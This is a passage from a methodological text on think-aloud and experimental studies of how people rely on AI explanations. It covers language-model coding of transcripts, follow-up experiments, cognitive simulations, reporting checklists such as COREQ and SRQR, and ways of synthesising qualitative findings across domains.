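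The other 2025 study, *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, used 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud as they made risky choices. Xie, Xiong and Wilson found that language models given the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. The transcripts therefore contain information about the choices, but a model can predict a choice without correctly identifying the reasons for it, for example when someone says "I'll take the safe one." The participants also received no AI advice or explanations.

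Later studies come closer to coding reasons. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), a model identified reasons from a fixed list in people's written accounts of their choices between lotteries, and these reasons fitted the actual choice in 95% of trials. But people can give a reason that fits their choice without having used it. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs to predict how each of 72 people chose between gambles. Adding think-aloud transcripts to the model's input changed the type of the best program for 69% of participants and improved predictions of new choices on average. The transcripts therefore helped narrow down how people might be choosing, but the study did not test whether a model could label individual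 remarks correctly.

Most evidence on labelling comes from other kinds of text. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that published kappas for agreement between models and humans range from 0.46 to 1.0 when the models apply an existing codebook. It also describes a study by Jennings and colleagues in which 42% of the codes that GPT-4 created were unreasonable. When models applied existing codes, they tended to read too much into tone, lose track of meaning between passages and confuse hypothetical events with real ones. All these mistakes would matter when coding a loan officer's remarks. For example, "I'd refuse if it weren't for the job" describes a hypothetical refusal, and "It won't know that" is unclear without the previous remark.

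In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested how well agreement between coders measures the quality of their coding. Three people and five language models applied 72 codes to about 2,500 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The researchers measured the overlap between two coders as the number of codes both had used divided by the number either had used. It averaged 0.52 between humans but 0.30 between humans and models. An education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. When the expert had a preference between a human's coding and a model's, they chose the human's 265 times and the model's 250 times.

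The results varied widely by model and code. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's coding to the human coders' in 59% of comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 37%. The models' coding matched the humans' best when the teacher's wording made the code obvious, as with grading. For codes that required working out a teacher's unstated purpose, the expert often sided with the humans. When only one side had marked a message as adapting a task to pupils at different levels, the expert supported 86% of the humans' uses of the code and 27% of the models'. The human coders also shared some errors. They agreed fairly well with each other on when a teacher was planning a whole lesson, but the expert supported only 32% of their disputed uses of that code, compared with 56% of the models'. These percentages are rough because there was only one expert and most codes had few disputed cases.

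If the same holds for talk about explanations, models should be good at finding where an officer reads out a score and worse at telling whether the officer used it to test the prediction or to defend it. The closest evidence is *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), in which a researcher and several models coded interviews from a study of decision aids. Agreement reached 0.738 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, after the team refined the unclear codes. The team used the researcher's division of the interviews into units because it picked out the relevant passages better than the models' divisions did. But interviews contain fewer unfinished sentences than think-aloud sessions, and their meaning depends less on where someone is pointing.

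A good codebook helps models as well as people. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models coded transcripts of conversations between users and AI systems. Their agreement with the human author rose from kappas of 0.68–0.81 with an earlier set of rules to 0.84–0.91 with a full codebook. But other models were poor at predicting which codes human readers would agree on, so a team has to check each code on its own transcripts. Often, one person checks a sample of the model's labels. For *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a model coded 17,407 chatbot messages and a human coder verified 10%, with extra examples of the rare codes. If the coder can see the model's labels, the check may overstate agreement, so it is better for people to code the sample before seeing them.

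A team coding talk about explanations should give the coding model the whole case, including the column of screen events, and compare its labels with those of two people who worked separately. The team could also record a few sessions for which it knows the right code in advance. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* used this idea for choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The researchers instructed people to decide in a particular way, and the models' ratings of the transcripts reflected the change. A bank could ask some officers to use the scores to look for mistakes and others to use them to justify the answer from the bank's model. If the coding model can't distinguish these sessions, the team shouldn't use it to code the rest for that difference.

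## Testing observed patterns in experiments and models

Suppose a bank has coded its sessions and found that officers tend to override the model when they believe it lacks information. The missing information may be the cause. But officers who read files closely may both find more notes the model lacks and trust the model less. The bank can't tell from the recordings which explanation is right. It also can't test the pattern on the recordings that suggested it, because the pattern will fit them whether or not it holds for anyone else. The bank needs new participants and a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

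### Turning a pattern into a prediction

One prediction to test is that officers will override the model more often when they read on the screen that it did not have the note about the car loan than when they read that it did. The bank can randomly assign officers to see one sentence or the other, keeping the applicant, the 46% and the scores the same. This prediction is better than "officers care about missing information", which almost any result would fit.

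What people notice in a session usually has several features that could explain their reaction, so choosing which to vary takes some thought. The note about the car loan was missing from the model, but it was also good news for the applicant. If officers are looking for reasons to approve people, they will ignore a note missing from the model when it counts against the applicant. The bank could therefore also vary whether the note is good or bad news.

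The researchers should also choose the main outcome before they collect any data. Here it could be the share of final decisions that go against the model. If a team measures eight unrelated outcomes and decides afterwards which one matters, it has a 34% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even when there is no real effect. To guard against this, the team can preregister the study by publishing a dated plan with its prediction, main outcome, sample size, analysis and rules for excluding people. It can still run other analyses, as long as it labels those results exploratory.

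### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) followed think-aloud sessions with a preregistered experiment. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details that a language model gives for its answer.

In June 2024, sixteen people with varying knowledge of language models thought aloud while using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one maths problem. Participants could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. They then answered the same questions again using suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong.

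In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants still agreed in nine. The researchers noted three features of the replies that seemed to shape reliance:

- **Explanations.** One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer.
- **Inconsistencies.** ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant checked the details over three more rounds of messages and got the right answer.
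- **Sources.** Across both rounds, participants gave a correct answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One had accepted an answer about a Go board until the sources showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

These observations had two limitations. ChatGPT explained its answers by default, so the researchers could not see what people did without an explanation. People who check sources may also be more careful in other ways.

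### The experiment with 308 people

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues had 308 people online answer eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with real AI systems and varied three things: whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had three clickable sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once. The main outcomes were how often people gave the same answer as Theta and how often they were correct.

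| People who gave Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 7 when it was wrong, averaged over replies with and without sources. For right answers without sources, explanations multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. The 4-point rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was statistically significant.

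The bottom row overstates how much people relied on Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so that people would need the AI. Most people would therefore have answered wrongly without Theta, which is probably why they agreed with its bare answers more often when those answers were wrong. The comparisons between columns are more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of reply shown with each question.

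Theta was also right only half the time. Under those conditions, people did best with sources alone (52.6% correct, against 51.5% with both). But if people responded to a more accurate AI's right and wrong answers as they did to Theta's, they would do better with both once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With a 90%-accurate AI, they would get about 74% correct with both and 69% with sources alone. A team choosing a display therefore needs to know how often its own model is wrong.

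### Which observations held up

The experiment confirmed that explanations make people rely more on a language model and that sources help people resist wrong answers. It also found that explanations increase reliance almost as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right, which the sessions could not show.

However, people checked sources less often in the online experiment than in the think-aloud sessions. In the sessions, participants checked them in 63.8% of the cases where ChatGPT provided any. Online, people opened at least one in only 25.8% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud may have changed people's behaviour. That is plausible, but participants in the sessions had often asked for the sources, and people are more likely to open sources they have asked for.

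When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. The researchers randomly assigned who had sources but not who opened them, so part of the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% may come from differences between people who choose to open sources and people who don't.

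The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker, because the researchers did not vary them. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil said "yes" to two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison was preregistered and the result fits what people said in the sessions, but it rests on three questions, which people might have answered differently even without the contradictions. Agreement without any explanation was 73.2%, so a contradiction may do little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. A proper test would compare the same explanation with and without the contradiction.

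The experiment did not test some of the observations from the sessions. Theta gave one reply and answered no follow-up questions, so nobody could see it change its answer, as the participant with the Tesla question had. All the sources were real and relevant, so the experiment could not test the loss of confidence that session participants had described when links were broken.

The sessions and the experiment both used replies from mid-2024. ChatGPT rarely gave sources then unless people asked, and it made mistakes that today's much stronger models would mostly avoid. The rates at which people saw contradictions and sources in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current rates. The finding that explanations persuade people of wrong answers has held up better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that when people could not check an answer, both the model's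 reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made them more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

### From spoken strategies to simulated users

Researchers can also turn what people say into a computer program that makes decisions the same way, then check whether its choices match those of other people. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) began with 20 students who thought aloud while predicting an AI's output, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. The students saw five attributes of each wine. Some also saw importance scores, which show how much an attribute mattered but not which label it favoured, and others saw signed scores, which show both.

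The researchers call one of the strategies they heard "attribution sum". A student with importance scores remembered that high sulphates went with Label 2, but chose Label 1 because the other attributes together seemed to outweigh the sulphates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the scores are 4 for sulphates, 3 for alcohol, 2 for vinegar taint and 1 for pH, and that the last three all favour Label 1. The total for Label 1 is then 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2. The program turns this total into a probability:

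P(Label 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ × total))

The setting ζ (zeta) controls how decisively a simulated person responds to the total. They choose Label 1 in 73% of cases when ζ is 0.5 and in 98% when it is 2.

The program also has to work out which label each attribute favours. It searches its stored earlier cases for similar values of that attribute and gives more weight to recent ones, so a case four times as old counts half as much. It treats cases that fall below a threshold as forgotten. When the screen shows signed scores, the sign already indicates which label the attribute favours, and the program only has to add the scores.

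The researchers then had 335 people do the task online and fitted the program to each person's choices, 18 at a time. They compared it with three standard machine-learning models. The table gives the probability that each typically assigned to the choice a person made, where guessing would give 50%. The BIC score penalises a model for every adjustable setting, and lower is better.

| | No explanation | Importance scores | Signed scores |
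|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the person's choice, CoAX | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Probability of the person's choice, best standard model | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| BIC, CoAX | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| BIC, best standard model | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 |

CoAX predicted people's choices better with every display, but it has more adjustable settings. After the BIC penalizes these extra settings, CoAX is only slightly ahead with the first two displays and clearly behind with signed scores, although the paper marks it as the best fit there too. Guessing, which has no settings, would score 25.0. The penalty is large when there are only 18 choices to fit, so these scores don't refute the strategies, but they are weak evidence of which strategy a particular person used.

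The simulated and real groups had very similar average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. The researchers had taken the simulated people's settings and mix of strategies from the same real people, which made a close match more likely. Predicting the choices of a new group would be a harder test.

In a companion study, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model (CoXAM). They listened to 24 students using two kinds of explanation of a whole model, either weights to multiply by each attribute or a decision tree of if-then rules. The students predicted the AI's output and tried to reverse it by changing one attribute. The researchers identified seven strategies, and CoXAM selects among them by trading off expected accuracy against time.

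They then tested 340 people online. Across 12 conditions, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy was 0.91 for predicting the output and 0.72 for reversing it. Individual choices were much harder to match. For predictions, CoXAM typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 60%. It beat most of the simpler models, but several of those did worse than guessing.

The most convincing result from this study does not depend on simulation. Students had said that they forgot the decision tree's thresholds once it was off the screen. Online, people predicting the AI's output for mushrooms were right 78.7% of the time with the tree in view and 63.9% without it, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. By contrast, when people used rules to try to reverse an output, CoXAM attributes about 43% of their attempts to repeating a change they had made before, but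 nobody observed them doing this. To check, researchers could record new participants thinking aloud on the same task and compare the strategy they describe with the one CoXAM assigns.

Both studies also excluded people who failed questions about the display, 165 in the first and 300 in the second. A bank that wants to know how officers misread scores would need to include such people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using the simulations to form hypotheses, which studies with real users must then test.

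### Using sessions to explain a result

Sessions can also help explain an experiment's results. *Show me the evidence* tested whether explaining an AI's uncertainty would help people decide when to use its verdicts on factual claims. In the main experiment, people used the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. People used wrong predictions 32.1% of the time with an explanation of uncertainty, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% with neither.

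In the pilot sessions, people at first read the evidence and ignored the AI, which may help explain this result. Even with the revised task, people in the experiment named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. If they could judge a claim from the documents, the wording of the explanation may not have mattered much. This could also be why explanations were less persuasive here than in the study with Theta, where people had to follow a link to check a claim.

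The pilot sessions came before the experiment, though, so nobody could ask the five participants about its results. Most of the published reasons come from comments that the online participants typed at the end. One wrote that reading the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Such comments are useful, but participants were recalling their reasons afterwards. One complaint came up in both the pilot and the experiment. A pilot participant wanted to know where the evidence came from, and online participants said they found it hard to trust without knowing this.

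The lack of a difference may also be partly due to the small sample. With about 70 people per group and four wrong predictions each, the 4-point gap between verdict explanations and no explanation has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Everyone in the fact-checking experiment could open the evidence documents, so the experiment can't show whether having them made the explanations matter less. To find out, researchers would have to run a new experiment that hides the documents from a random half of the participants, and see whether the explanations then lead people to accept more wrong predictions. They could also ask a dozen new people to think aloud while judging the same claims, giving only half of them the documents. If they held these sessions after the new experiment,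 they could choose the claims on which its groups had differed most and hear how people used the explanations without documents to check them against.

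## Reporting the study and judging a report

Readers can't watch the recordings from a think-aloud study, so they have to judge it from what the researchers publish. Suppose a bank reports that its officers trusted the explanations too much. To check this, readers need to know what was on the screen, whether the model was right and what the researcher had asked. The table lists what a team should publish, in the article or in a supplement.

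| What to publish | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every instruction, prompt and closing question, word for word | Whether the researchers drew attention to the explanation or asked for reasons |
| A legible screenshot of every screen, in the order participants saw them | Whether a misreading could have come from the layout |
| The prediction and true outcome for each case, and the model's accuracy on these cases and on test data | Whether following the model was a mistake |
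| The model, its version, the explanation method and the dates of the sessions | Whether current systems still behave this way |
| A row for each participant, with job, experience, and knowledge of the subject, of AI and of the tool | Who the "experts" were |
| The rule for sorting people into groups, with any exceptions and exclusions | Whether another team would form the same groups |
| The codebook, with definitions and examples | What each label covers |
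| Who coded, and whether they knew the outcomes, the groups and the expected result | Whether expectations could have influenced the codes |
| The cases that did not fit, and how many there were | How far the pattern holds |
| Who built the tool, who paid for the study, and how the researchers knew the participants | Who stood to gain from a good result |

Without the true outcomes, readers can't tell whether a participant's doubt about a prediction was justified or mistaken. Researchers can easily forget to report them if they think of their study as being about reasoning rather than accuracy. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), two clinicians thought aloud about predictions of who would need hospital care. The researchers state that the model was wrong about patients 6 to 10. One clinician spent longer on those patients before turning to the explanations, while the other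 did not. Because readers know which predictions were wrong, they can consider whether the first clinician had noticed a problem, though those patients may simply have been harder to assess.

A participant table can compromise privacy. In a department of 20 people, colleagues could recognise someone from their age, sex and job title. The team can give ranges instead of exact figures and leave out details that don't affect the findings. In a study of explanations, a loan officer's experience with AI is usually more useful to readers than their age.

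### COREQ and SRQR

Many health journals endorse a checklist for reporting qualitative research called COREQ. Tong, Sainsbury and Craig developed it from 76 items in 22 earlier checklists, removing or merging most of the items and adding two of their own (*Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)*, 2007). The resulting 32 items are for interviews and focus groups, and cover who did the interviewing, what participants knew about that person, how many people refused to take part, which prompts the researchers used, how many people coded the data, and whether the themes came from the data or were chosen in advance. Authors should also label each quotation, for example by participant number, and describe cases that differ from the rest.

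The Standards for Reporting Qualitative Research (SRQR, 2014) have 21 items and apply to all qualitative methods, including observation, so they suit a think-aloud study better. Under SRQR, authors also give reasons for their main choices, declare funding and conflicts of interest, and explain how they recognised saturation instead of just saying they reached it.

Neither list was designed for studies in which people respond to an AI system, so neither has an item about one. A team could satisfy all 53 items without reporting whether any of the system's predictions were right. COREQ's item on software covers only the software that researchers use to manage their data.

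Guidelines for AI research don't fill this gap either. Fehring, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, point out that existing guidelines mainly cover clinical trials of AI and the development or evaluation of models. Their planned extension, COREQ+LLM, is for studies in which a language model helps with the research, such as by coding transcripts. The literature review behind it excludes studies that only evaluate a model or ask people what they think of one. The extension will therefore be useful to a bank that uses a language model to code its sessions, but it probably won't cover what the bank should report about its lending model. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (2026) lists what researchers who use a language model should disclose, including its version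 and settings, the complete prompts, and how they checked the output.

COREQ has also attracted a lot of criticism, as Buus, Ong and colleagues note in *Constructing Research Quality*. Critics worry that authors will tick boxes without thinking about their methods, and that journals apply a list made for interviews to every kind of qualitative study. *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes* (2026), a review of research on transplant patients, responded by adapting the list. It removed 19 items, added four and changed two, which left 17. The review used these to show where reporting varied, not to score the quality of the studies. This is sensible, since a team can describe a bad study completely. For a study of explanations, researchers could start from SRQR and add the rows above that concern the model, the screens and the participants' knowledge of AI.

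### "Most participants", "9 of 12" or no number

Four of the 22 checklists used to develop COREQ had an item on numerical data, but COREQ has none. Researchers disagree about whether a qualitative report should contain counts.

Researchers who leave out counts have good reasons. In an open conversation, not everyone gets the same questions, and someone who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. A count can also distract from what people meant, since one officer's remark may explain more than nine others agreeing. And readers are likely to read 9 of 12 participants as 75% of all loan officers, which a small, hand-picked sample can't support.

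The argument for reporting counts is that words like "most" and "several" are also claims about quantity, but readers can't check them. Naqvi and colleagues report that "several experts" blamed SHAP for problems in the data and the model, and that two of the 12 did not. "Several" could mean that all ten of the others made this mistake, or that only three did and the remaining seven may not have mentioned it, which would make the finding much weaker. The researchers had the transcripts and could have given the number.

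Counts are worth giving for anything that every participant had the same chance to do, such as opening a document, overriding the model or answering a closing question. Counts of unprompted remarks are minimums, and the report should label them that way. For a broad interpretation, it is more useful to identify the participants who support it and those who contradict it than to give a count. Percentages are best avoided in small samples because they make the numbers look more precise than they are.

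| What the team observed | Claims too much | Claims too little | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 officers treated a score as a forecast | "75% of loan officers misread the scores" | "Some officers misread the scores" | "Nine of the 12 officers treated a score as a forecast at least once" |
| 3 of 12 said unprompted that the data might be old | "Only a quarter of officers worried about old data" | "Concerns about the data came up" | "Three of the 12 officers raised the age of the data without being asked. We did not ask the others" |
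| 8 of 12 experts and 4 of 11 novices checked the data first | "Experts check the data first, whereas novices do not" | "People differed in where they started" | "Eight of the 12 experts and four of the 11 novices checked the data first, a difference that could be due to chance" |
| Remarks that seem to be about avoiding blame | "Officers use explanations to avoid blame" | "Blame was a theme" | "We interpret remarks by officers 2, 5 and 11 as attempts to avoid blame. Officer 7 rejected this idea" |

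### What participant numbers let a reader check

If every quotation has a participant number, readers can compare it with the participant table and with everything else that person said. Naqvi and colleagues provide both the numbers and a table, so readers can see that the paper is inconsistent about which groups participants 12 and 23 belong to.

Two quotations are labelled "P12, Novice", which agrees with the table. The researchers also quote participant 12 as an expert, but the quoted words, "how SHAP values are calculated", appear again later, credited to participant 21, who is an expert in the table. Somebody most likely swapped the digits, in which case the finding about experts stands. The expert label could also be left over from an earlier classification. Participant 12 scored 84% on the AI test, well above the cut-off for experts, so the team must have moved this person to the novices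 after the interview. The researchers could settle the matter by checking the transcript.

It is harder to explain why the researchers cite Participant 23, an expert, among the novices. No other passage repeats this participant's complaint about the denser plots, so readers have nothing to compare it with. If the participant number is correct, at least one expert disliked the displays that experts supposedly preferred.

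Participant numbers also let readers see whose words represent a group. Participants 15, 19 and 20 supply about two thirds of the quotations attributed to experts, and participants 1, 9 and 18 supply none. The three most quoted experts are also the only people in the study whose job title is data scientist. They may have been quoted more because they expressed themselves well, and the researchers coded everyone's transcripts. But readers will learn much less from the quotations about how the AI researchers and engineers among the experts used SHAP.

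### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return after treatment. The system's example-based explanations show past patients who influenced the prediction, with details of their illness and treatment.

Ten oncologists thought aloud on video calls while looking at static screens for two patients, one straightforward and one complex. For the straightforward patient, they saw the risk of relapse, 61%, before the researchers added the explanation. Afterwards they answered five questions with two options each, such as whether the system was confusing, and said whether they would use and recommend it. The sessions lasted 13 to 18 minutes.

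Seven of the ten said the explanation confused them, and five found the system overwhelming. Four considered it useful as it was, and three would recommend it to a colleague. According to the screen, the prediction was based on more than 1,000 patients, but the explanation showed only two or three, and some oncologists thought the score came from those few. Participant 6 asked whether the system had compared the patient with the two on the screen or with a bigger group. Others wanted to know which details mattered most, or asked for a calculator to show how a treatment changed the risk.

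Knowing about this misunderstanding is useful to anyone designing example-based explanations. Some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants had taken four similar photographs of food as proof that the AI had data behind its answer, whereas some of the oncologists took two or three similar patients as a sign that the AI had very little data.

The next table applies the reporting list to the study.

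| Item | What readers can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The practice task about choosing shoes, the main prompts and the closing questions | How often the researchers reminded people to talk |
| Screens | Both are in a supplement | What people were looking at as they spoke, since the team recorded only audio |
| Accuracy | 68% on 200 patients the model had not seen | Whether either of the two patients relapsed |
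| Model and explanation | The type of model and the explanation method, with references | How the explanation would work in daily use |
| Participants | Seven women and three men, aged 35 to 45, from one department | Each person's seniority and experience with AI |
| Groups and exclusions | A single group. The team excluded an 11th person, who had helped develop the model | Whether specialists and trainees reacted differently |
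| Codebook | Five themes, each with a definition | The codes behind the themes |
| Coders | Two researchers read half the transcripts separately, then coded all of them together | How often they disagreed, and whether they had helped build the system |
| Cases that did not fit | Some favourable remarks, and totals for most closing questions | Who gave which answer |
| Stake in the tool | Two of the authors developed the explanation method | Whether the participants knew this |

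The missing outcomes matter most where an oncologist disagreed with the system. Participant 6 said "This is not correct for me" about the complex patient, because the similar patient shown had received different surgery and treatment. Readers can't tell whether this doubt was justified. The patients came from existing records, so the team could probably have reported whether their cancer returned. The 68% accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many patients relapsed. If 65% of patients never relapsed, a model that always predicted no relapse would be almost as accurate.

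Anjara and colleagues published their prompts, so readers can see that the oncologists had no decision to make. The main prompt was "Can you tell me what you are thinking?", and nobody had to choose a treatment or schedule a follow-up appointment. The study is therefore good evidence about first impressions but not about reliance. The closing questions also show that the researchers asked everyone directly about confusion, so it is safer to treat the seven reports of confusion as answers to a question than as unprompted complaints.

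The totals contradict one of the study's conclusions. The researchers write that those who found the explanations overwhelming still said the system was missing something. But five people found them overwhelming and only four said something was missing, so at least one of the five did not say this. A table with a row for each of the ten oncologists would have shown how many gave both answers.

The participant numbers are more helpful with the quotations. Readers can see from them that six of the 20 quotations come from participant 3 and none from participants 7 or 11. Readers can also follow participant 4, an oncologist who found that the explanation made everything clearer but later called it "not very relevant in our daily work". A reader who saw only the first remark would count this participant as a supporter of the system.

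The themes deserve some caution. Before the study, the researchers expected clinicians to judge the system by its credibility and usefulness, and two of the five themes are "perception of credibility" and "perception of utility". Yet the researchers describe their analysis as inductive, meaning that the themes came from the data. Braun and Clarke (2024) list confusing themes with topics as a common problem in such analyses, and these two look like topics the team chose in advance. The quotations under them are still informative, but finding these themes doesn't confirm the hypothesis. The team also judged after six sessions that it had reached saturation, but it didn't give a count of new codes that would let readers check.

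Several people involved in the study had a stake in the system. Two authors had developed the explanation method, and the project's manager translated the two Spanish transcripts. Some authors belong to the oncology department at the project's main hospital, so the participants may have been judging their colleagues' work. These connections would more likely produce praise than criticism, which makes the reports of confusion more believable.

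The researchers conclude that thinking aloud guided the design much better than their earlier meetings with clinicians, but there is more reason to doubt this. Those meetings took place early in the project and involved two oncologists, while the think-aloud study had ten oncologists and a prototype for them to react to. Ordinary interviews might have done just as well under the same conditions. To find out, the team would have had to interview similar oncologists about the same two screens and compare the problems they raised with those from the think-aloud sessions.

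## Comparing findings across domains

Seven of the ten oncologists in Anjara and colleagues' study said that an explanation based on similar past patients confused them. A bank that plans to show its loan officers similar past applicants can't tell from that study whether to expect the same reaction, because loan officers and oncologists differ in much more than the subject of their decisions.

### Why medicine and finance are hard to compare

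In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, physicians planning sepsis treatment often considered a treatment simply because the AI had mentioned it. The loan professionals in Nah and Benbasat's study were harder to influence. When the program concluded that a firm was accepting low asset turnover in return for a higher profit margin, one of them called this "a dangerous conclusion" and blamed the low turnover on bad management.

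Any of several differences besides the field could explain why the loan professionals resisted the computer more than the physicians did. The loan professionals had an average of 13 years of experience in financial analysis, while the physicians were just starting to make such decisions independently. The professionals also worked in groups of three with colleagues from the same institution and had to reach agreement. Their program gave written arguments for its conclusions, which they could dispute, whereas most of the physicians' screens showed facts about similar patients.

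Neither group's decision affected anyone. In real workplaces, people have reasons to follow a system that have nothing to do with its explanations. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes such reasons among staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Both see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later have to leave home. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, who thought aloud as they made decisions.

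The score came without an explanation, and the tool's designers had told workers little about it because they feared workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers came up with their own explanations. They bet on what a score would be, and some calculated it with and without a relative to see what changed. They identified many of the real inputs this way but got some wrong. For example, they believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, although extra children lowered it.

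Workers overrode the score when they knew something it left out. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. But workers sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment, because a team at the agency monitored how often they overrode it. In a log, those decisions would look like trust in the tool. Eight of the 13 workers had been in their jobs for at least five years, so anyone comparing them with novices elsewhere could mistake the effect of the agency's pressure for an effect of experience.

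The table compares some of the studies in which researchers watched or interviewed people.

| Study | Decision | Explanation | Stakes | Time available | Meaning of "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebovitz and colleagues, breast imaging | Whether a patient has cancer | None | Real patients | Under three minutes per patient | All were hospital radiologists |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | How to treat sepsis | Mainly facts about similar past patients | Old records | 30 to 45 minutes for four patients | All were physicians new to deciding alone |
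| Anjara and colleagues | None | Two or three similar past patients | None | 13 to 18 minutes for two patients | All were oncologists from one department |
| Nah and Benbasat | How sound a loan applicant's finances are | Written reasons for each conclusion | Fictitious firm | Until three people agreed | Loan professionals, compared with students |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Whether to investigate a report about a child | None | Real families | Whatever the calls allowed | No separate expert group |
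| Naqvi and colleagues | None | SHAP charts | None | 68 minutes on average | Data scientists who knew more about machine learning |
| Kim and colleagues, bird app | None | Mock-ups of four kinds | A hobby | About an hour | Knowledge of birds and of AI, recorded separately |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | A person's income or profession | Feature scores or two similar people | None | 37 decisions in about 45 minutes | Nobody, since the tasks needed no training |

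No two rows in the table differ in only one column. The last column is especially hard to compare because two papers can use "experts" for very different groups of people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses the word for anyone who feels competent at the task, with or without credentials. Pooling that result with one about loan professionals would mix self-perceived competence with professional experience.

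### Combining qualitative studies

Researchers can still learn from dissimilar studies if they compare what people did as well as the headline results. Two of the main methods for this are meta-ethnography and framework synthesis.

In meta-ethnography, which the education researchers George Noblit and Dwight Hare introduced in 1988, reviewers list the main concepts in each study and try to translate them into one another. Mao and Benbasat's participants asked for an explanation when the output looked anomalous. The lung radiologists zoomed in when the AI marked a spot they hadn't expected, and Sivaraman and colleagues' physicians looked for more signs when the AI flagged something odd about a patient. A reviewer could translate all three findings into the idea that surprise makes people check.

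Some findings conflict across domains, and the reviewer has to explain why. A few similar cases reassured some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants, who were judging plates of food, but worried some of the oncologists. Perhaps the oncologists expected evidence from hundreds of patients, as in a clinical trial, while the people judging food had no particular expectations.

The reviewer can also combine findings into a broader argument. Lebovitz and colleagues thought that time and the quality of the other images helped explain why only the lung radiologists engaged with their tool. Together with the idea about surprise, this suggests that an unexpected output makes people check when they have time and something to check it against. The combined claim is more useful to a bank than the original findings, but it still needs testing.

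Framework synthesis starts from a set of headings chosen in advance. A team might use "what prompted the person to look at the explanation", "what they compared it with" and "what they did next", then sort the material from every study under them. This is quicker and easier to divide among several people, and the gaps are easy to see. But reviewers may force material under headings that don't suit it. A framework based on laboratory studies would have no place for the hotline workers who agreed with a score because someone was counting their overrides. The team should add a heading for that and reread the other studies to see whether it applies to them too.

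With either method, reviewers usually have only the published quotations, which the original researchers chose to support their own themes.

Reviewers can then rate each combined finding with GRADE-CERQual, a system for judging how much confidence a finding from qualitative research deserves. They begin by assuming high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have serious concerns about any of four questions:

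- **Methodological limitations:** could flaws in the studies have produced the finding?
- **Coherence:** how well does the finding fit the data, including the cases that point the other way?
- **Adequacy:** are there enough data, and are they detailed enough?
- **Relevance:** how closely do the people, tasks and settings match the ones the reviewers are asking about?

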